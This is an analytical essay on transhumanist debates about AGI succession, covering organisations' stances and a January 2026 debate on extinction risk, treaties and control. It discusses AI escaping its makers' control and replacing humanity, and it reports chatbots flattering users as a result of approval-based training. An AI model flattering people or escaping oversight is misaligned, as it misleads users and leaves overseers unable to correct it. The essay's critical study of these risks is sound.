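| Humans become machines | Can refuse, but may fall far behind | Sam Altman, the Cyborgs |
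| AIs live beside humans as persons | Lives on, among neighbours who may be far more powerful | Giulio Prisco, Ben Goertzel |

Giulio Prisco, who reviewed the January 2026 debate for Mindplex, wants people to get used to thinking of AIs as "conscious persons like us - our mind children". He would treat them as part of humanity, and he says thank you and goodbye to the ones he uses. He takes the phrase "mind children" from Moravec, but leaves out Moravec's idea that humans would fade away. But he also writes that the future belongs to AGI and superintelligence, and if so, the machines would decide how long they coexisted with humans.

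Prisco replies to Yudkowsky's worry about black boxes that people are also black boxes to one another, and they get along without ever being fully aligned. That is true, but no single person is powerful enough for their disagreement with everyone else to wipe out humanity.

Treating AIs as persons also makes it harder to say who is responsible for what they do. If the law counted an AI as a person, its maker could blame the AI. *Goertzel & Lanier clash over AI autonomy & control* (Salmon, 2026) reports that Lanier thinks law and society need a clear line of responsibility. Max More's plan to hold AI companies liable needs one too.

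Altman has been the plainest advocate of humans becoming machines. According to Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, he wrote in 2017 that humanity could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. A year earlier, he had told *The New Yorker* that he would love to have his brain uploaded. But more recently, in a tweet quoted in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he said OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

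Musk is harder to place. In August 2014 he wrote that he hoped humanity was not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has nothing left to do. If humanity were one, Arena Magazine writes, its last job would be to "sit back and watch the show". Later, in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that humans must merge with machines to overcome the threat from AI. By July 2026 he doubted that humans would stay in charge. Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* reports that he put the chance that AI contributes to human extinction at 10–20%, and concluded that it was better to keep building AI since nobody could realistically stop it.

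On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) says this recast his old warning, but notes that he still raises concerns about safety. The AI critic Gary Marcus took the post to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines.

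The post doesn't go quite that far, because superintelligence could reach the stars while people went on living. But Musk did not include human survival in his definition of success. Zvi Mowshowitz had already concluded, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, that Musk seemed not very concerned about human survival, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. Musk has clearly moved from dread towards acceptance. But he also told *The Economist* that his feelings about AI swing between exhilaration and terror within a single day, so no single statement is a reliable guide to his view.

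Planning to let AIs run the world, which Mowshowitz discusses as "handoverism" in *Being Against Handoverism*, is different from any of these hopes. People could live long and comfortable lives under it. Giving up control would be a serious loss, but the AIs would not have replaced them.

### What Goertzel and de Garis concede

Goertzel and de Garis are friends, and they agree that machines could far surpass people. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Goertzel recalled a split on the Extropians' mailing list. Many subscribers expected upgraded humans to stay ahead of machines. About a tenth, including Goertzel and Yudkowsky, thought it obvious that human intelligence was far below the limit set by physics. Goertzel credited de Garis with the idea that a grain of sand could hold vastly more intelligence than the whole human species.

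On Future Day 2026, an annual event for futurists, the two men debated whether an artilect war is inevitable and whether humanity should accept becoming the "number two" species. According to the programme in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel responds*, de Garis opened for more than twenty minutes and Goertzel replied for fourteen. The moderator, Adam Ford, then asked what would motivate an AI to behave morally, and Goertzel discussed whether a superintelligence would be indifferent or compassionate towards people. Both men made concessions on that question in interviews the same year.

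De Garis has argued the Cosmist case for decades without ever fully joining the Cosmists, and he concedes a great deal to the Terrans. Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* reports that when he spoke to the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, he was still torn between the grandeur of artilects and their danger, and doubted that humans could guarantee long-term control of self-improving machines. He was already worried in 2000, when he said he was glad that he would die peacefully in his bed and that he feared for his grandchildren.

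Goertzel, an optimist, has a mathematical argument that a well-designed AGI which already cares about people would probably go on caring as it rewrote itself. But he concedes that the argument works only for a very capable mind, which could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He couldn't prove the same for an AGI of roughly human ability. He fears that stage most, because governments and companies would be trying to use such machines for their own ends. He also hasn't managed to convince himself that an AGI which "starts out an asshole" would probably become kind.

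Goertzel has seen small failures in his own laboratory. His team is experimenting with OmegaClaw, an agent that can rewrite its own code and has sometimes broken itself by doing so. It now tries changes on a copy first. When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, Goertzel jokingly answered π percent and said that nobody has a rational way to estimate it.

Even so, Goertzel told Shapira that he would double the speed of all AI research if he could. He expects his own group to reach AGI before the big companies do, and it would still be first if everyone went twice as fast. Relying on this is risky, since those companies have far more money. Goertzel says that the mainstream industry is not building the compassionate AGI he considers safe, so by his own reasoning he would have cause for alarm if he lost the race. He calls himself "more d/acc than e/acc", where the "d" can stand for decentralised,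 democratic or defensive.

None of this makes Goertzel a successionist. He wants AGI to cure ageing and to care about humans and other sentient beings. Unlike de Garis's Cosmists, he doesn't think humanity has to choose between building gods and surviving.

### Wonders with nobody to enjoy them

Suppose the machines that replaced people built great cities, proved theorems and settled the galaxy, but felt nothing. Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called such a society a "Disneyland without children". He described how competition for work among digital minds could produce it without anyone intending it. If enjoyment, play and conscious reflection used up computing time, minds that handed one task after another to faster, unconscious programs would win the work. There might eventually be immense wealth but nobody to benefit from it.

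Successionists can reply that consciousness comes with intelligence. The most intelligent beings we know of are conscious, but they all have evolved brains, so this is weak evidence that intelligent computers would be conscious too. A better reply is that successionists would welcome only conscious successors, since an AI that felt nothing would hardly be a "worthy" one. Mowshowitz reads Musk as also insisting on consciousness.

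Nobody has a test for whether a machine is conscious. Ray Kurzweil expects people to treat AI as conscious whatever scientists can prove, and Prisco finds this very encouraging. It ought to worry a successionist, because a chatbot that has learned from human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. People might therefore leave the world to machines that only seemed to enjoy it, and nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

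### People who would rather stay

Even if the machines are conscious and happy, living people's wish not to be replaced is still an objection. Suppose a trillion contented machines could exist only if eight billion people died. Someone who simply adds up happiness has to prefer the machines. But the same reasoning would allow a happier nation to wipe out a less happy one, and hardly anybody accepts that.

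Moravec could answer that he never proposed killing anyone. He expected humanity to make way for machines as parents make way for their children, without violence. But parents make way because they age and die. If transhumanists get what they most want, people will stop aging and could live for a thousand years, and they wouldn't make way for machines unless something forced them to.

Patel raised a different objection with Sutton, that calling AIs our offspring doesn't settle whether to trust them with the world. The Nazis were human, he said, and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis. He thought people should at least try to give AIs good values, as parents do with children.

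Sutton replied that most people already have no influence over atom bombs or nation states, that the present state of the world is pretty bad, and that humans shouldn't feel entitled to a good future just because they were here first. He is right that most people have little influence, but a tenant with no say in how her building is run can still object when the landlord demolishes it with her inside. Later in the conversation, Sutton nearly conceded the objection when he said that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", which he called a very important point. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because people can't refuse something that will happen anyway.

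### Is transhumanism pro-extinction?

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, argues that the wish for human extinction extends far beyond avowed successionists. Torres, who groups transhumanism with several related movements under the label TESCREAL, also applies the charge to doomers. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres infers from this that Alexander finds a future without superintelligence unacceptable, and calls him a pro-extinctionist of the same kind as Yudkowsky.

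*The Nation* and *Truthdig* make a similar argument against Altman. Uploaded people would have no bodies, would never age and could share memories directly, so they would amount to a new species. Even the outcome Altman considers good would therefore end humanity. *The Nation* adds that the rich would own the computers and keep everybody else out.

A species can go extinct because all its members die, which is what people dread, or because they gradually turn into something else, which need not kill anyone. Torres describes the utopians' plan as a superintelligence that "transforms those who want to be transformed", which implies that everyone else could remain human. If that choice were real, "pro-extinction" would be a misleading name for the plan. The name is fair for Sutton and the Cosmists, because they would accept a future without any people.

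The charge is also stronger in the case of uploading. If the copy is not the person whose brain was destroyed to make it, a population that uploaded itself would have killed itself while believing it had become immortal. It is also unclear how free the choice to upload would be, since anyone who declined would still have to live in a world run by uploaded minds and AIs.

Torres says that almost none of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive want superintelligence or any other digital posthumans to take over. But when de Garis asked his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction, the vote usually fell between 60 to 40 in favour and 60 to 40 against. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines aren't typical, so Torres is probably closer to the truth about people in general. Torres cites no survey, though, so the claim is still a guess.

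Torres also complains that the utopians haven't thought hard about how a human-run world would become an AI-run one, and warns that the transition could lead to war, though Torres advocates only debate and persuasion. De Garis, however, had thought about the transition, and had concluded two decades earlier that it could lead to war.

### If everyone agreed on the facts

Most people in this dispute would change sides if their forecasts changed. Max More wants AGI because it might save lives, so he would have no reason to want it if he were sure it would kill everyone. Yudkowsky would like humanity to build superintelligence once people understand how to do it safely.

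Some of the disagreement over succession is about facts too. Suppose everyone knew that AGI would kill all humans and then fill the galaxy with machines that felt nothing. Successionists who think our successors must be conscious would join the doomers. Only a Cosmist who valued intelligence or power for its own sake could still favour building it.

Suppose everyone knew that the machines would kill all humans and then lead rich, happy and conscious lives. Yudkowsky, Goertzel and More would still oppose building them, while a consistent successionist would support it. They would disagree about whether living people have a claim not to be replaced by something better, and no experiment could settle that, because they would already agree about what was going to happen.

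This disagreement doesn't line up with the division between person-affecting and impersonal views in Bostrom's work on timing. A person-affecting view gives no reason to favor succession, since all the benefits go to beings who don't exist yet. On an impersonal view, extinction is terrible mainly because it prevents so many good lives, and happy machines could live such lives. So the impersonal view, which usually makes people most anxious about human extinction, can also make them indifferent to it if they think well enough of the machines.

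De Garis's vote doesn't show how many people hold the successionist position. He asked whether to build artilects even though they "might" decide to wipe out humanity. A person could vote yes out of awe at the machines or because the risk seemed small. To separate these motives, he would have had to ask who would still vote yes if extinction were certain.

The same doubt applies to Sutton and Musk. Sutton's four steps are a forecast, and Musk keeps building AI because he believes nobody can stop it. If governments did stop it, both men would have to say whether they had wanted machines to inherit the world or had only been resigned to it.

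## Where do transhumanist organisations and their members stand?

The people who argue most about AGI speak for themselves, even when they hold office in a transhumanist organisation. The organisations have committed themselves to much less, and it is hard to find out what their ordinary members think.

### What Humanity+ has committed itself to

Humanity+ takes no position in its declaration, mission statement or home page on whether anyone should build AGI, slow it down or ban it. Its home page describes an AI Strategic Foresight Advisory Board that challenges "both Doomsday predictions and Utopian assumptions", which rules out only the two extremes. In *Our Mission*, Humanity+ lists AI and AGI among its main subjects, next to longevity, and promises to correct misconceptions about them. But the ones it corrects are about other things, such as the idea that transhumanists want immortality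 for an elite.

Both camps can quote the declaration by Baily and colleagues because it gives equal priority to reducing existential risks, which Yudkowsky could cite, and to preserving life and health, which Max More could cite.

Two other clauses bear on arguments made after the board adopted the text in 2009. One says that people have moral responsibilities towards future generations. A member who accepts it can't easily settle the question of AGI by counting only people now alive, as Bostrom does in his work on timing. The other supports the well-being of all sentient beings, including any future "artificial intellects". That is a reason to treat conscious machines well once they exist, but not a reason to create them, still less to let them replace people.

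Humanity+'s events and columns have leaned towards building AGI. Its *Conferences, Summits, Roundtables, Publications* describes a global AI summit planned for 2024 with a focus on "Existential Opportunity", a phrase More had used in the title of his 2023 essay against the doomers. In a 2025 column, *A Win for Proactionary AI Policy*, its executive director, Edward Hudgins, welcomed the American government's AI Action Plan as a victory for the proactionary principle over the precautionary one. He complained that American legislators, mostly in the states, had proposed more than 1,000 AI regulations that year, most of them "innovation-killing". He would rather let companies try different solutions to the problems AI causes and see which ones win.

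Hudgins lists deepfakes, intellectual property and security as problems. He does not mention extinction or AGI, so the column is only indirect evidence of what he thinks about building AGI. It is even weaker evidence of Humanity+'s position, since it is a signed opinion and not a board resolution.

The advisory board could eventually produce a position. Human+ AI Project's *human ai*, a page on Natasha Vita-More's website, names three of the board's members. Peter Voss is an entrepreneur who helped to coin the term AGI and has spent decades trying to build it. Sadie Stock was a university student when she joined, and Marouane Jaouat is a sociologist who studies transhumanism and its concern with existential risk. Voss is unlikely to vote for a ban, but three names are too few to predict what the whole board would recommend. The same page accuses Yudkowsky of treating a possible disaster as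 inevitable. That criticism comes from Vita-More's project, and Humanity+ has not adopted it.

### Who runs Humanity+?

Sources disagree about who holds which office, so readers can easily mistake one person's opinion for the organisation's. Vita-More was executive director of Humanity+ until August 2024. According to Humanity+'s *Changes at Humanity Plus and Our Future Path*, she then became President Emeritus, and the board chose one of its members, Hudgins, to replace her. Humanity+'s *Our Futurist Community!* dates the announcement to 12 December 2024. Some reference pages still list Vita-More as director, and Humanity+ spells her successor's name both "Hudgins" and "Hudgens".

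It is less clear who chairs Humanity+. Ben Goertzel held the post in 2010, and *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, an article about his appearance on the London Futurists podcast, describes him as the current chair. But CoinDesk's *Dr Ben Goertzel* (2024) says he "has also served as" chair, which suggests he had left the post by then. Humanity+ listed José Cordeiro as vice chair in autumn 2024.

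Goertzel, who no longer chairs the main transhumanist organisation, has a firm opinion on policy. His conclusion is the title of an interview by The Trajectory, *Regulating AGI May Do More Harm Than Good*. A reader who thinks he is still the chair might report this as the organisation's view, but it would be his own view even if he still held the post.

### An election with both views on the ballot

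Humanity+'s 2023 board election was something close to a members' vote on the dispute. Members could fill two seats, and Humanity+'s *elections 2023* (2023) contains the five candidates' statements.

Didier Coeurnelle, a Belgian jurist who hopes to live to at least 200, was standing for a second term. He wanted to combine work on longevity and existential risks, especially those from AGI, which he called "probably the most important question at the moment". Hudgins, who was not yet director, wrote that he had been working to replace "unfounded fears" about AI and robotics with an appreciation of what they could do for the economy and society. A third candidate, Wei Sun, had worked with Goertzel's company SingularityNET on projects in China and offered her knowledge of the AI industry.

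Hudgins was on the board by the end of 2024, but this is weak evidence of what members think of AGI. The candidates also differed in nationality, experience and politics. A member could have voted for Coeurnelle because of his many years of campaigning against ageing, without sharing his worry about AI, or for Hudgins because of his four decades in public policy. Members also don't choose the whole board. Coeurnelle said that some directors were unelected, and complained that four board members had recently decided that two others, himself included, must step down.

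### The technoprogressives

Coeurnelle was also vice-president and spokesperson of the French transhumanist association, AFT Technoprog. Like David Wood, its members call themselves technoprogressives.

The association signed the Technoprogressive Declaration of 2014 together with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) and groups from Germany and Spain. In the closing lines, which appear in IEET's *What is Technoprogressivism?*, the signatories express confidence that emerging technologies can help reduce the risks humanity faces, and that countries working together can meet natural and man-made threats. A treaty against superintelligence would need that kind of cooperation, but an accelerationist could argue that AGI is the most powerful technology for reducing those risks. Humanity+ was not listed among the signatory organisations, although Adam Ford, then a member of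 its board, signed as an individual.

Coeurnelle, a senior figure in the French association, shares one of the doomers' main worries about AGI. However, he expressed it while running for office in a different organisation, and he did not call for a ban.

The IEET's best-known voice is the American sociologist James Hughes. Hughes (2026), in *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, counts existential risks from AI among present threats, along with the far right, the climate crisis and the wealth of oligarchs. He thinks the central political question is how to assert democratic control. He gave this address in London in September 2026, at a conference that the IEET and London Futurists co-hosted. Hughes (2026), in *IEET News*, reports that 140 people came and disagreed on everything "from the Singularity to the minimum wage".

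The agenda Hughes presented there, developed with a colleague, includes a universal basic income, rights over one's own body, and "making AGI a public utility". This last proposal fits neither camp well. It requires somebody to build AGI, so Hughes isn't asking for a permanent ban, but it would also let the public delay AGI, which is far from what e/acc wants. The proposal deals mainly with the danger that a few owners will use AGI to dominate everyone else. It does less about the danger that nobody will be able to control AGI, because a misaligned superintelligence would be no safer if a government owned it than if a company did.

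London Futurists, which Wood chairs, is a discussion forum. It gives its mission as "serious analysis of radical scenarios" and wants to avoid excessive optimism and pessimism. That mission commits it to studying AGI, whatever its members conclude. Its invitation to the September conference, *The Technoprogressive Opportunity*, asked how society can decide which technologies to encourage and which to constrain, and how it can stop powerful people from ignoring the decision. Anyone who supports a pause has to answer the second question, but a supporter of light regulation could ask it too.

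The conclusion that Wood has reached for himself, that world leaders should constrain superintelligence, does not bind the members of London Futurists.

### The US Transhumanist Party and Zoltan Istvan

The US Transhumanist Party's core ideals include using science and technology to extend human life greatly, and using science, technology and rational discussion to reduce existential risks. As with Humanity+'s declaration, members who accept both ideals can still disagree about AGI, since one may see it as the way to a longer life and another as the greatest existential risk.

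Zoltan Istvan, the journalist and author who founded the Transhumanist Party and ran for president as its nominee, promoted AGI for years but has since come to doubt that anyone should build it. AGI Podcast's *Becoming one with technology* introduces him as one of the most vocal campaigners in the United States for integrating technology into people's lives. In Mind Matters' *Robert Marks & Zoltan Istvan Debate AI and Transhumanism*, he debated Marks, an engineer who thinks that AI can never be creative, conscious or able to understand what it does.

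Marks and Yudkowsky both warn about AI, but for nearly opposite reasons. Marks expects harm from malicious people and unintended consequences, and doesn't believe a machine could ever think as people do. Yudkowsky's warning depends on machines outthinking people. A transhumanist who has always expected very capable AI, as Istvan has, can therefore turn against AGI without becoming more sceptical about technology, simply by losing confidence that people could control it or that it would treat them well. Yudkowsky changed his mind in the same way twenty years earlier.

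Istvan's change of mind doesn't bind the party he founded, any more than his earlier enthusiasm did.

### How many transhumanists hold each view?

The surveys that come closest to the question have asked either the wrong people or the wrong thing.

The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its own members, who are the right people to ask, but it did so in the 2000s. A member who welcomed AGI in 2005 was imagining a carefully designed machine in the distant future, and may feel differently about a neural network that a company plans to release next year.

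LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten have surveyed their readers more recently. Some of those readers came for the advice on reasoning or the book reviews and are not transhumanists. Those who are transhumanists are not typical of the movement, because Yudkowsky's arguments about AI help draw people to LessWrong. A survey of people who attend Goertzel's conferences would probably be just as skewed towards accelerationists.

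Wood's own survey, Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, asked directly about AGI. It was open to everyone who believed they had good insights to share, transhumanist or not. It was a Delphi survey, in which participants see one another's comments and can revise their answers over several rounds. Wood headed one part of the introduction "*Not* an opinion poll", and the purpose was to find out where people could agree and what divided them.

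For one question, participants estimated the probability that an incident involving AI would rapidly kill at least a billion people within ten years of the creation of AGI. They could choose from ten answers, from "over 90%" down to "absolutely zero", and the published comments vary nearly as much. Tony Czarnecki thought that an AGI which escaped human control without human values would almost certainly cause extinction. Tim Pendry accepted some risk, but called the idea of a billion deaths in ten years "excessively alarmist and even hysterical". A participant called Simon chose 1% because he thought AI would need robot bodies on a mass scale to do so much harm. Another, Neil, said his estimate would go up if people halted work on AI, because they would then face the finished AGI without having learned from weaker versions.

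Wood chose which comments to publish based on their quality, so counting them would not show how common each opinion was. The question also measures fear of AGI rather than opposition to it. Two people might both answer "around 10%", but one might want AGI banned while the other, who is 80 and ill, might want it as soon as possible. Neil thinks a halt would raise the risk, so he would not see a higher risk as a reason to halt.

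A better survey would ask a transhumanist organisation's members separate questions about how likely they think a catastrophe is, whether they want AGI built, and what would change their minds. It would also need answers from members who don't care much about the subject. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 members, 100 of whom want AGI stopped. If 60% of those 100 reply, but only 10% of the other 900 do, the survey will receive 60 answers from opponents of AGI and 90 from everyone else. Opponents would seem to make up 40% of the membership instead of 10%. If accelerationists were more likely to reply, the survey would overstate their share instead.

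Public debate distorts the picture in the same way, but to a greater degree, because almost everyone who takes part has strong views. Many of the best-known speakers also have careers tied to one side. Goertzel and Voss run companies that aim to build AGI, and Yudkowsky's institute campaigns against it. A member who joined for cryonics or longevity news and is unsure about AGI has little reason to write an essay saying so.

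The same few people also hold posts in several organisations. According to the London Futurists podcast, Wood chairs that group, sits on the board of the IEET, directs the LEV Foundation and advises SingularityNET. A count of the organisations whose leaders want superintelligence restrained would therefore include him three times. SingularityNET is Goertzel's company, and it is trying to build the kind of machine that Wood wants to postpone.

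## What happened when the two sides debated in 2026?

On 9 January 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More argued about AGI on Zoom, as they had on the Extropians' mailing list more than twenty years before. Humanity+ held the event without a moderator, for an audience that registered by donation.

Vita-More's invitation, *AI and Human Change*, gave each speaker a role. Yudkowsky would call for a global halt, More would defend "informed risk-taking", and Sandberg would bring long-term risk modelling and caution. Vita-More would talk about "cognitive co-evolution", by which she meant people adapting as machine intelligence grows. She promised "better questions—not reassurances" and said the speakers weren't trying to reach a consensus. Their failure to reach one therefore doesn't make the debate a failure, but it is still reasonable to ask whether they answered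 each other.

Humanity+ edited the recording, which lasts 70 minutes, and released it in late January. The fullest written account is an unsigned summary by Stellar Moments. It groups the exchanges by subject, so the exact order of some is uncertain.

### The opening

Two days before the event, Vita-More told extropolis, a mailing list where several old Extropians still post, that "a few Commentators" would join the four speakers. According to Mindplex, they were Ray Kurzweil, Nell Watson, Sadie Stock, Michael Masucci and Edward Hudgins. Kurzweil, whom Vita-More interviewed, predicted that people would treat AI as conscious without waiting for proof. Stock, a student, complained that universities restrict AI to protect their old ways of teaching when they should be preparing students to live with it.

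Peter Voss introduced the debate. Both he and Stock sit on Humanity+'s AI advisory board, and Vita-More helped organise the debate as well as speaking in it. Yudkowsky was therefore a guest among people who mostly disagreed with him. Nobody was responsible for making either side answer a question.

Voss called consciousness the most important issue in AI, though not a scientific one, because no test for it exists. He believes language models are already conscious, and he pointed to the more than one million people who use them as therapists. That shows that people find the models helpful or sympathetic, but it doesn't show that the models are conscious, since people also confide in diaries. The panel hardly discussed his claim.

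Vita-More tried to avoid the problem by saying that AI systems express preferences, and that this might be enough to give them a moral claim on us whether or not they are conscious. But a company can train a chatbot to express one preference today and the opposite tomorrow, and it is hard to see how both could create a duty.

She wanted "bilateral alignment", in which people also give some weight to what the machines prefer. She argued that every relationship needs some slack, and that people stop trading with someone who takes every dime on the table. She also doubted that even friends could be fully aligned. She said the four of them were "not aligned", even though they were good people who had known each other for decades.

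The four friends disagreed about almost everything on the agenda, but none wanted to kill the others, and each would have been upset if another had died. They were very well aligned in the sense that matters to Yudkowsky, who would be delighted with a superintelligence that differed from him only as much as Vita-More does.

### Is the danger only in today's AI?

More asked Yudkowsky whether any superintelligence would lead to disaster, or only one built with transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) and current training methods. Yudkowsky said he expected very similar trouble from any system its makers can't understand, and that they would need "extremely different technology" before he would begin to reconsider.

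He then said that watching people handle black-box AI had left him "much more pessimistic" about their chances even with a transparent design. He called current safety work a "complete clown show" and said he wouldn't trust today's companies to align even a fully transparent AI. His objection is therefore partly to the builders, and a breakthrough in interpretability would not remove it.

Yudkowsky compared interpretability to playing a clever game against an alien that is smarter than you and still getting smarter, but whose mind you have learned to read. The comparison is less discouraging than he intended, because a player who can read the alien's mind may see early on that the game is going badly and refuse to continue. Researchers could do the same with an AI if they could switch it off in time and their employers let them. Yudkowsky doubts both conditions equally.

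More doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence at all. He said they were reaching the limits of what larger scale could achieve and that developers were running out of good training data. Yudkowsky's first answer had already made this objection less important, since he would be just as afraid of a different black box. In his view, the danger would still come if More was right, but later.

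The doubt also looks less plausible now. In April, Clark (2026), in *Human extinction outlook*, sent the Extropians' chat list a quotation from *Nature* in which an AI researcher challenged anyone to find "a wall or a plateau" in the graphs. Clark's post also gave More some support. It reported that the *AI 2027* forecasters had moved their date for the singularity from late 2027 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because progress had been slower than they expected. But AI's mathematical proofs later in the year were hard to reconcile with More's claim that language models had reached their limits.

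### Stories, layers and paperclips

More found Yudkowsky's argument compelling as a story but not as a proof. He said the scenarios in Yudkowsky's book have a fixed ending. He asked why many AIs with different starting points and training should all turn against people, and why some of them wouldn't "satisfice" (stop when a result is good enough) or accept trade-offs between their goals.

Sandberg took a position between the two. He said that messy systems with vague, changeable objectives are closer to how human brains work. Instead of proof, he relied on layers of imperfect safeguards, which he called the Swiss cheese model because a hole in one slice usually has cheese behind it. In reply, Yudkowsky contrasted the claim in his book's title, that everyone dies, with the weaker claim that AI "might maybe possibly kill you".

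That reply restates his conclusion without giving Sandberg a reason to accept it. Sandberg conceded that the layers would eventually fail, but he did not say how soon. If all the safeguards fail together once in a thousand years on average, humanity has about a 90% chance of getting through a century, compared with about 13% if they fail once in fifty years. Neither Stellar Moments nor Mindplex reports anyone estimating the failure rate.

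Sandberg suggested that a danger needs central control when markets and private initiative can't contain it, as with nuclear weapons. He said computer viruses don't need central control because antivirus companies and friendly hackers roughly balance the people who write them, and he placed AI somewhere in between. Mindplex reports a similar proposal for a "technological immune system", with vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against harmful AI. The analogy with computer viruses holds as long as defenders can still learn from each attack, and the panel disagreed about whether that would be true of superintelligence.

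Sandberg was more worried about the near future, in which AI could help a malicious person do far more damage. He said that he had come close to making a biological weapon with a language model's help. A biosecurity researcher he told about this was dismissive at first, then went pale when Sandberg mentioned another paper he had been reading. Stellar Moments says that he "nearly synthesized" the weapon, which is probably an overstatement, since its account doesn't mention any laboratory work. The story is one man's recollection, but the researcher's reaction suggests that the model had supplied something an expert did not expect an amateur to have.

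The panel then returned to the paperclip machine, which both Yudkowsky and Sandberg thought they might have invented before Nick Bostrom made it famous. In Yudkowsky's version, the makers have lost control of the AI's goals, and tiny molecules shaped like paperclips happen to be the most efficient way for it to satisfy them. He said a mixture of goals wouldn't help, because an AI with "a thousand objectives, none of which is friendly to you" would look to you just like an AI with one. He compared it to Bill Gates, who wants many different things but won't give you a billion dollars.

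Gates is an awkward example for Yudkowsky. Gates won't make other people billionaires, but he doesn't kill them either, and he has spent billions on the health of strangers. Yudkowsky could correctly reply that Gates is human and lives under laws he can't override, but then the example doesn't support his argument. Yudkowsky also didn't answer More's question. More had asked why many AIs would behave alike and why none of them would settle for enough, but Yudkowsky explained why one AI with many goals could be dangerous.

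Sandberg was more hopeful, and suggested that AI might turn into something far richer than its makers intended. Natural selection favours only the spread of genes, he said, and he likened simple cells to paperclip machines. Yet selection "totally lost control" of humans, who care about much else. Yudkowsky answered that nature is wonderful but also horrifying, and that he didn't want to bet on a blind process.

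Yudkowsky argues from the same history that training can't be relied on to produce the goals trainers want, and the history supports his case better than Sandberg's. Humans are glad that natural selection no longer controls them. But in this comparison, the people building AI are in natural selection's position, so the AI that escaped their control would be the one to benefit.

### A hundred paranoid uploads

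The two men came closest to agreement on whole brain emulation. Sandberg has long favoured it and hoped cheaper computing would make it practical. Yudkowsky imagined a hundred uploaded people, all "extremely paranoid", who would alter one of the group, watch what changed, and repeat this until they were intelligent enough either to solve alignment or to become a superintelligence themselves. He had "some hope" for making people smarter, because you can check whether a person who began friendly is still friendly.

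This plan relies on layers much like Sandberg's. The other ninety-nine uploads are an imperfect safeguard, since they might miss a slow change or all share the same blind spot. Yudkowsky accepts approximate safety here because he trusts the starting material. Sandberg could usefully have pressed him on how much trust a well-trained AI would have to earn before the same method became acceptable.

### A treaty with bombers

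Vita-More asked Yudkowsky what he would do about people who built AI despite an agreement. He described a treaty in which the United States and China agree that nobody will build it. If North Korea broke the ban, the two powers would bomb its data centres with conventional weapons, because they would be "more scared of AI than they are scared of nuclear weapons". According to Mindplex, he would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if the strikes led to a conventional war.

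His verdict follows if he is right about the danger. A war that killed a million people would kill about one in 8,300 of those now alive. If the data centre were more likely than that to cause human extinction, the war would kill fewer people on average than leaving the data centre alone. But a strike might miss a hidden site or destroy a project that would have failed anyway, so an attacker would need good intelligence about its targets as well as to be right about the danger.

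North Korea has nuclear weapons, so the strikes might lead to a nuclear war. Yudkowsky's answer is that, in his scenario, the two powers fear AI more. But North Korea's leaders would not build AI if they feared it as much as he does. If they built it, they presumably thought it safe, and they would see the strikes as an ordinary attack on their country, to which they might respond with everything they had. A prior warning, inspections and an offer to share the benefits of safer AI might prevent this, but his scenario starts after such measures have failed.

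He also chose a weak country as the offender. Neither the United States nor China can bomb the other's data centres without risking a much larger nuclear war. Both would also be tempted to cheat on a treaty because of the power a superintelligence would give whoever controlled it. The treaty would have to depend on each country believing that its own superintelligence would destroy it too.

Sandberg, who believes dull treaties can be effective, didn't think the scenario was fanciful, but he warned that AI is getting harder to monitor as it becomes more efficient. Yudkowsky extended the point to biology with his "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

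The law is a joke, and nobody has measured such a trend, but it shows how a slow change can become dangerous. If the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world fell by one point every 18 months, it would drop from 145 to 130 in 22.5 years. About 11 million people alive have an IQ above 145 and about 190 million have one above 130, so about seventeen times as many people would be able to destroy the world.

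According to Stellar Moments' summary, Yudkowsky concluded that both AI and biotechnology need to be brought under control, perhaps by more coercive means than anyone would like. This partly concedes More's earlier argument that only a global authoritarian regime could really stop AI. Two governments can bomb a third without creating a world police state, but bombing won't be enough if the dangerous equipment eventually fits into a garage, as Yudkowsky's own law implies.

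A stronger objection to the treaty came up in another debate, *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, a four-hour discussion from the Foresight Institute, where Miller is a senior fellow. Miller shares Yudkowsky's long-term goals. But according to Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, he thinks a pause would make it more likely that a single superintelligence ends up dominating the world, which he considers the greatest danger. This could happen, for example, if every law-abiding developer stopped, leaving only a secret project with no rival to check it. Miller would rather spread power among many. Yudkowsky expects any superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, so he thinks the number of them hardly matters. Before they could agree on whether to pause, he and Miller would have to settle how likely that outcome is.

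### Predictions and values

Near the end, according to Stellar Moments, More complained that chatbots have become steadily more flattering, calling a question brilliant and then gathering support for whatever the user already believed. Sandberg's remedy was to tell the model not to flatter. More did not connect this with Yudkowsky's argument, but it is a good example of it. Companies wanted helpful assistants, but training them partly on people's approval made them flatter users.

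Yudkowsky said of the whole disagreement, "I think we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences." That is mostly true of this panel, but two people with identical forecasts could still disagree about how much coercion is worth accepting to lower a given risk, and More would probably accept less than Yudkowsky. Vita-More's belief that machines with preferences may have moral claims is also a matter of values.

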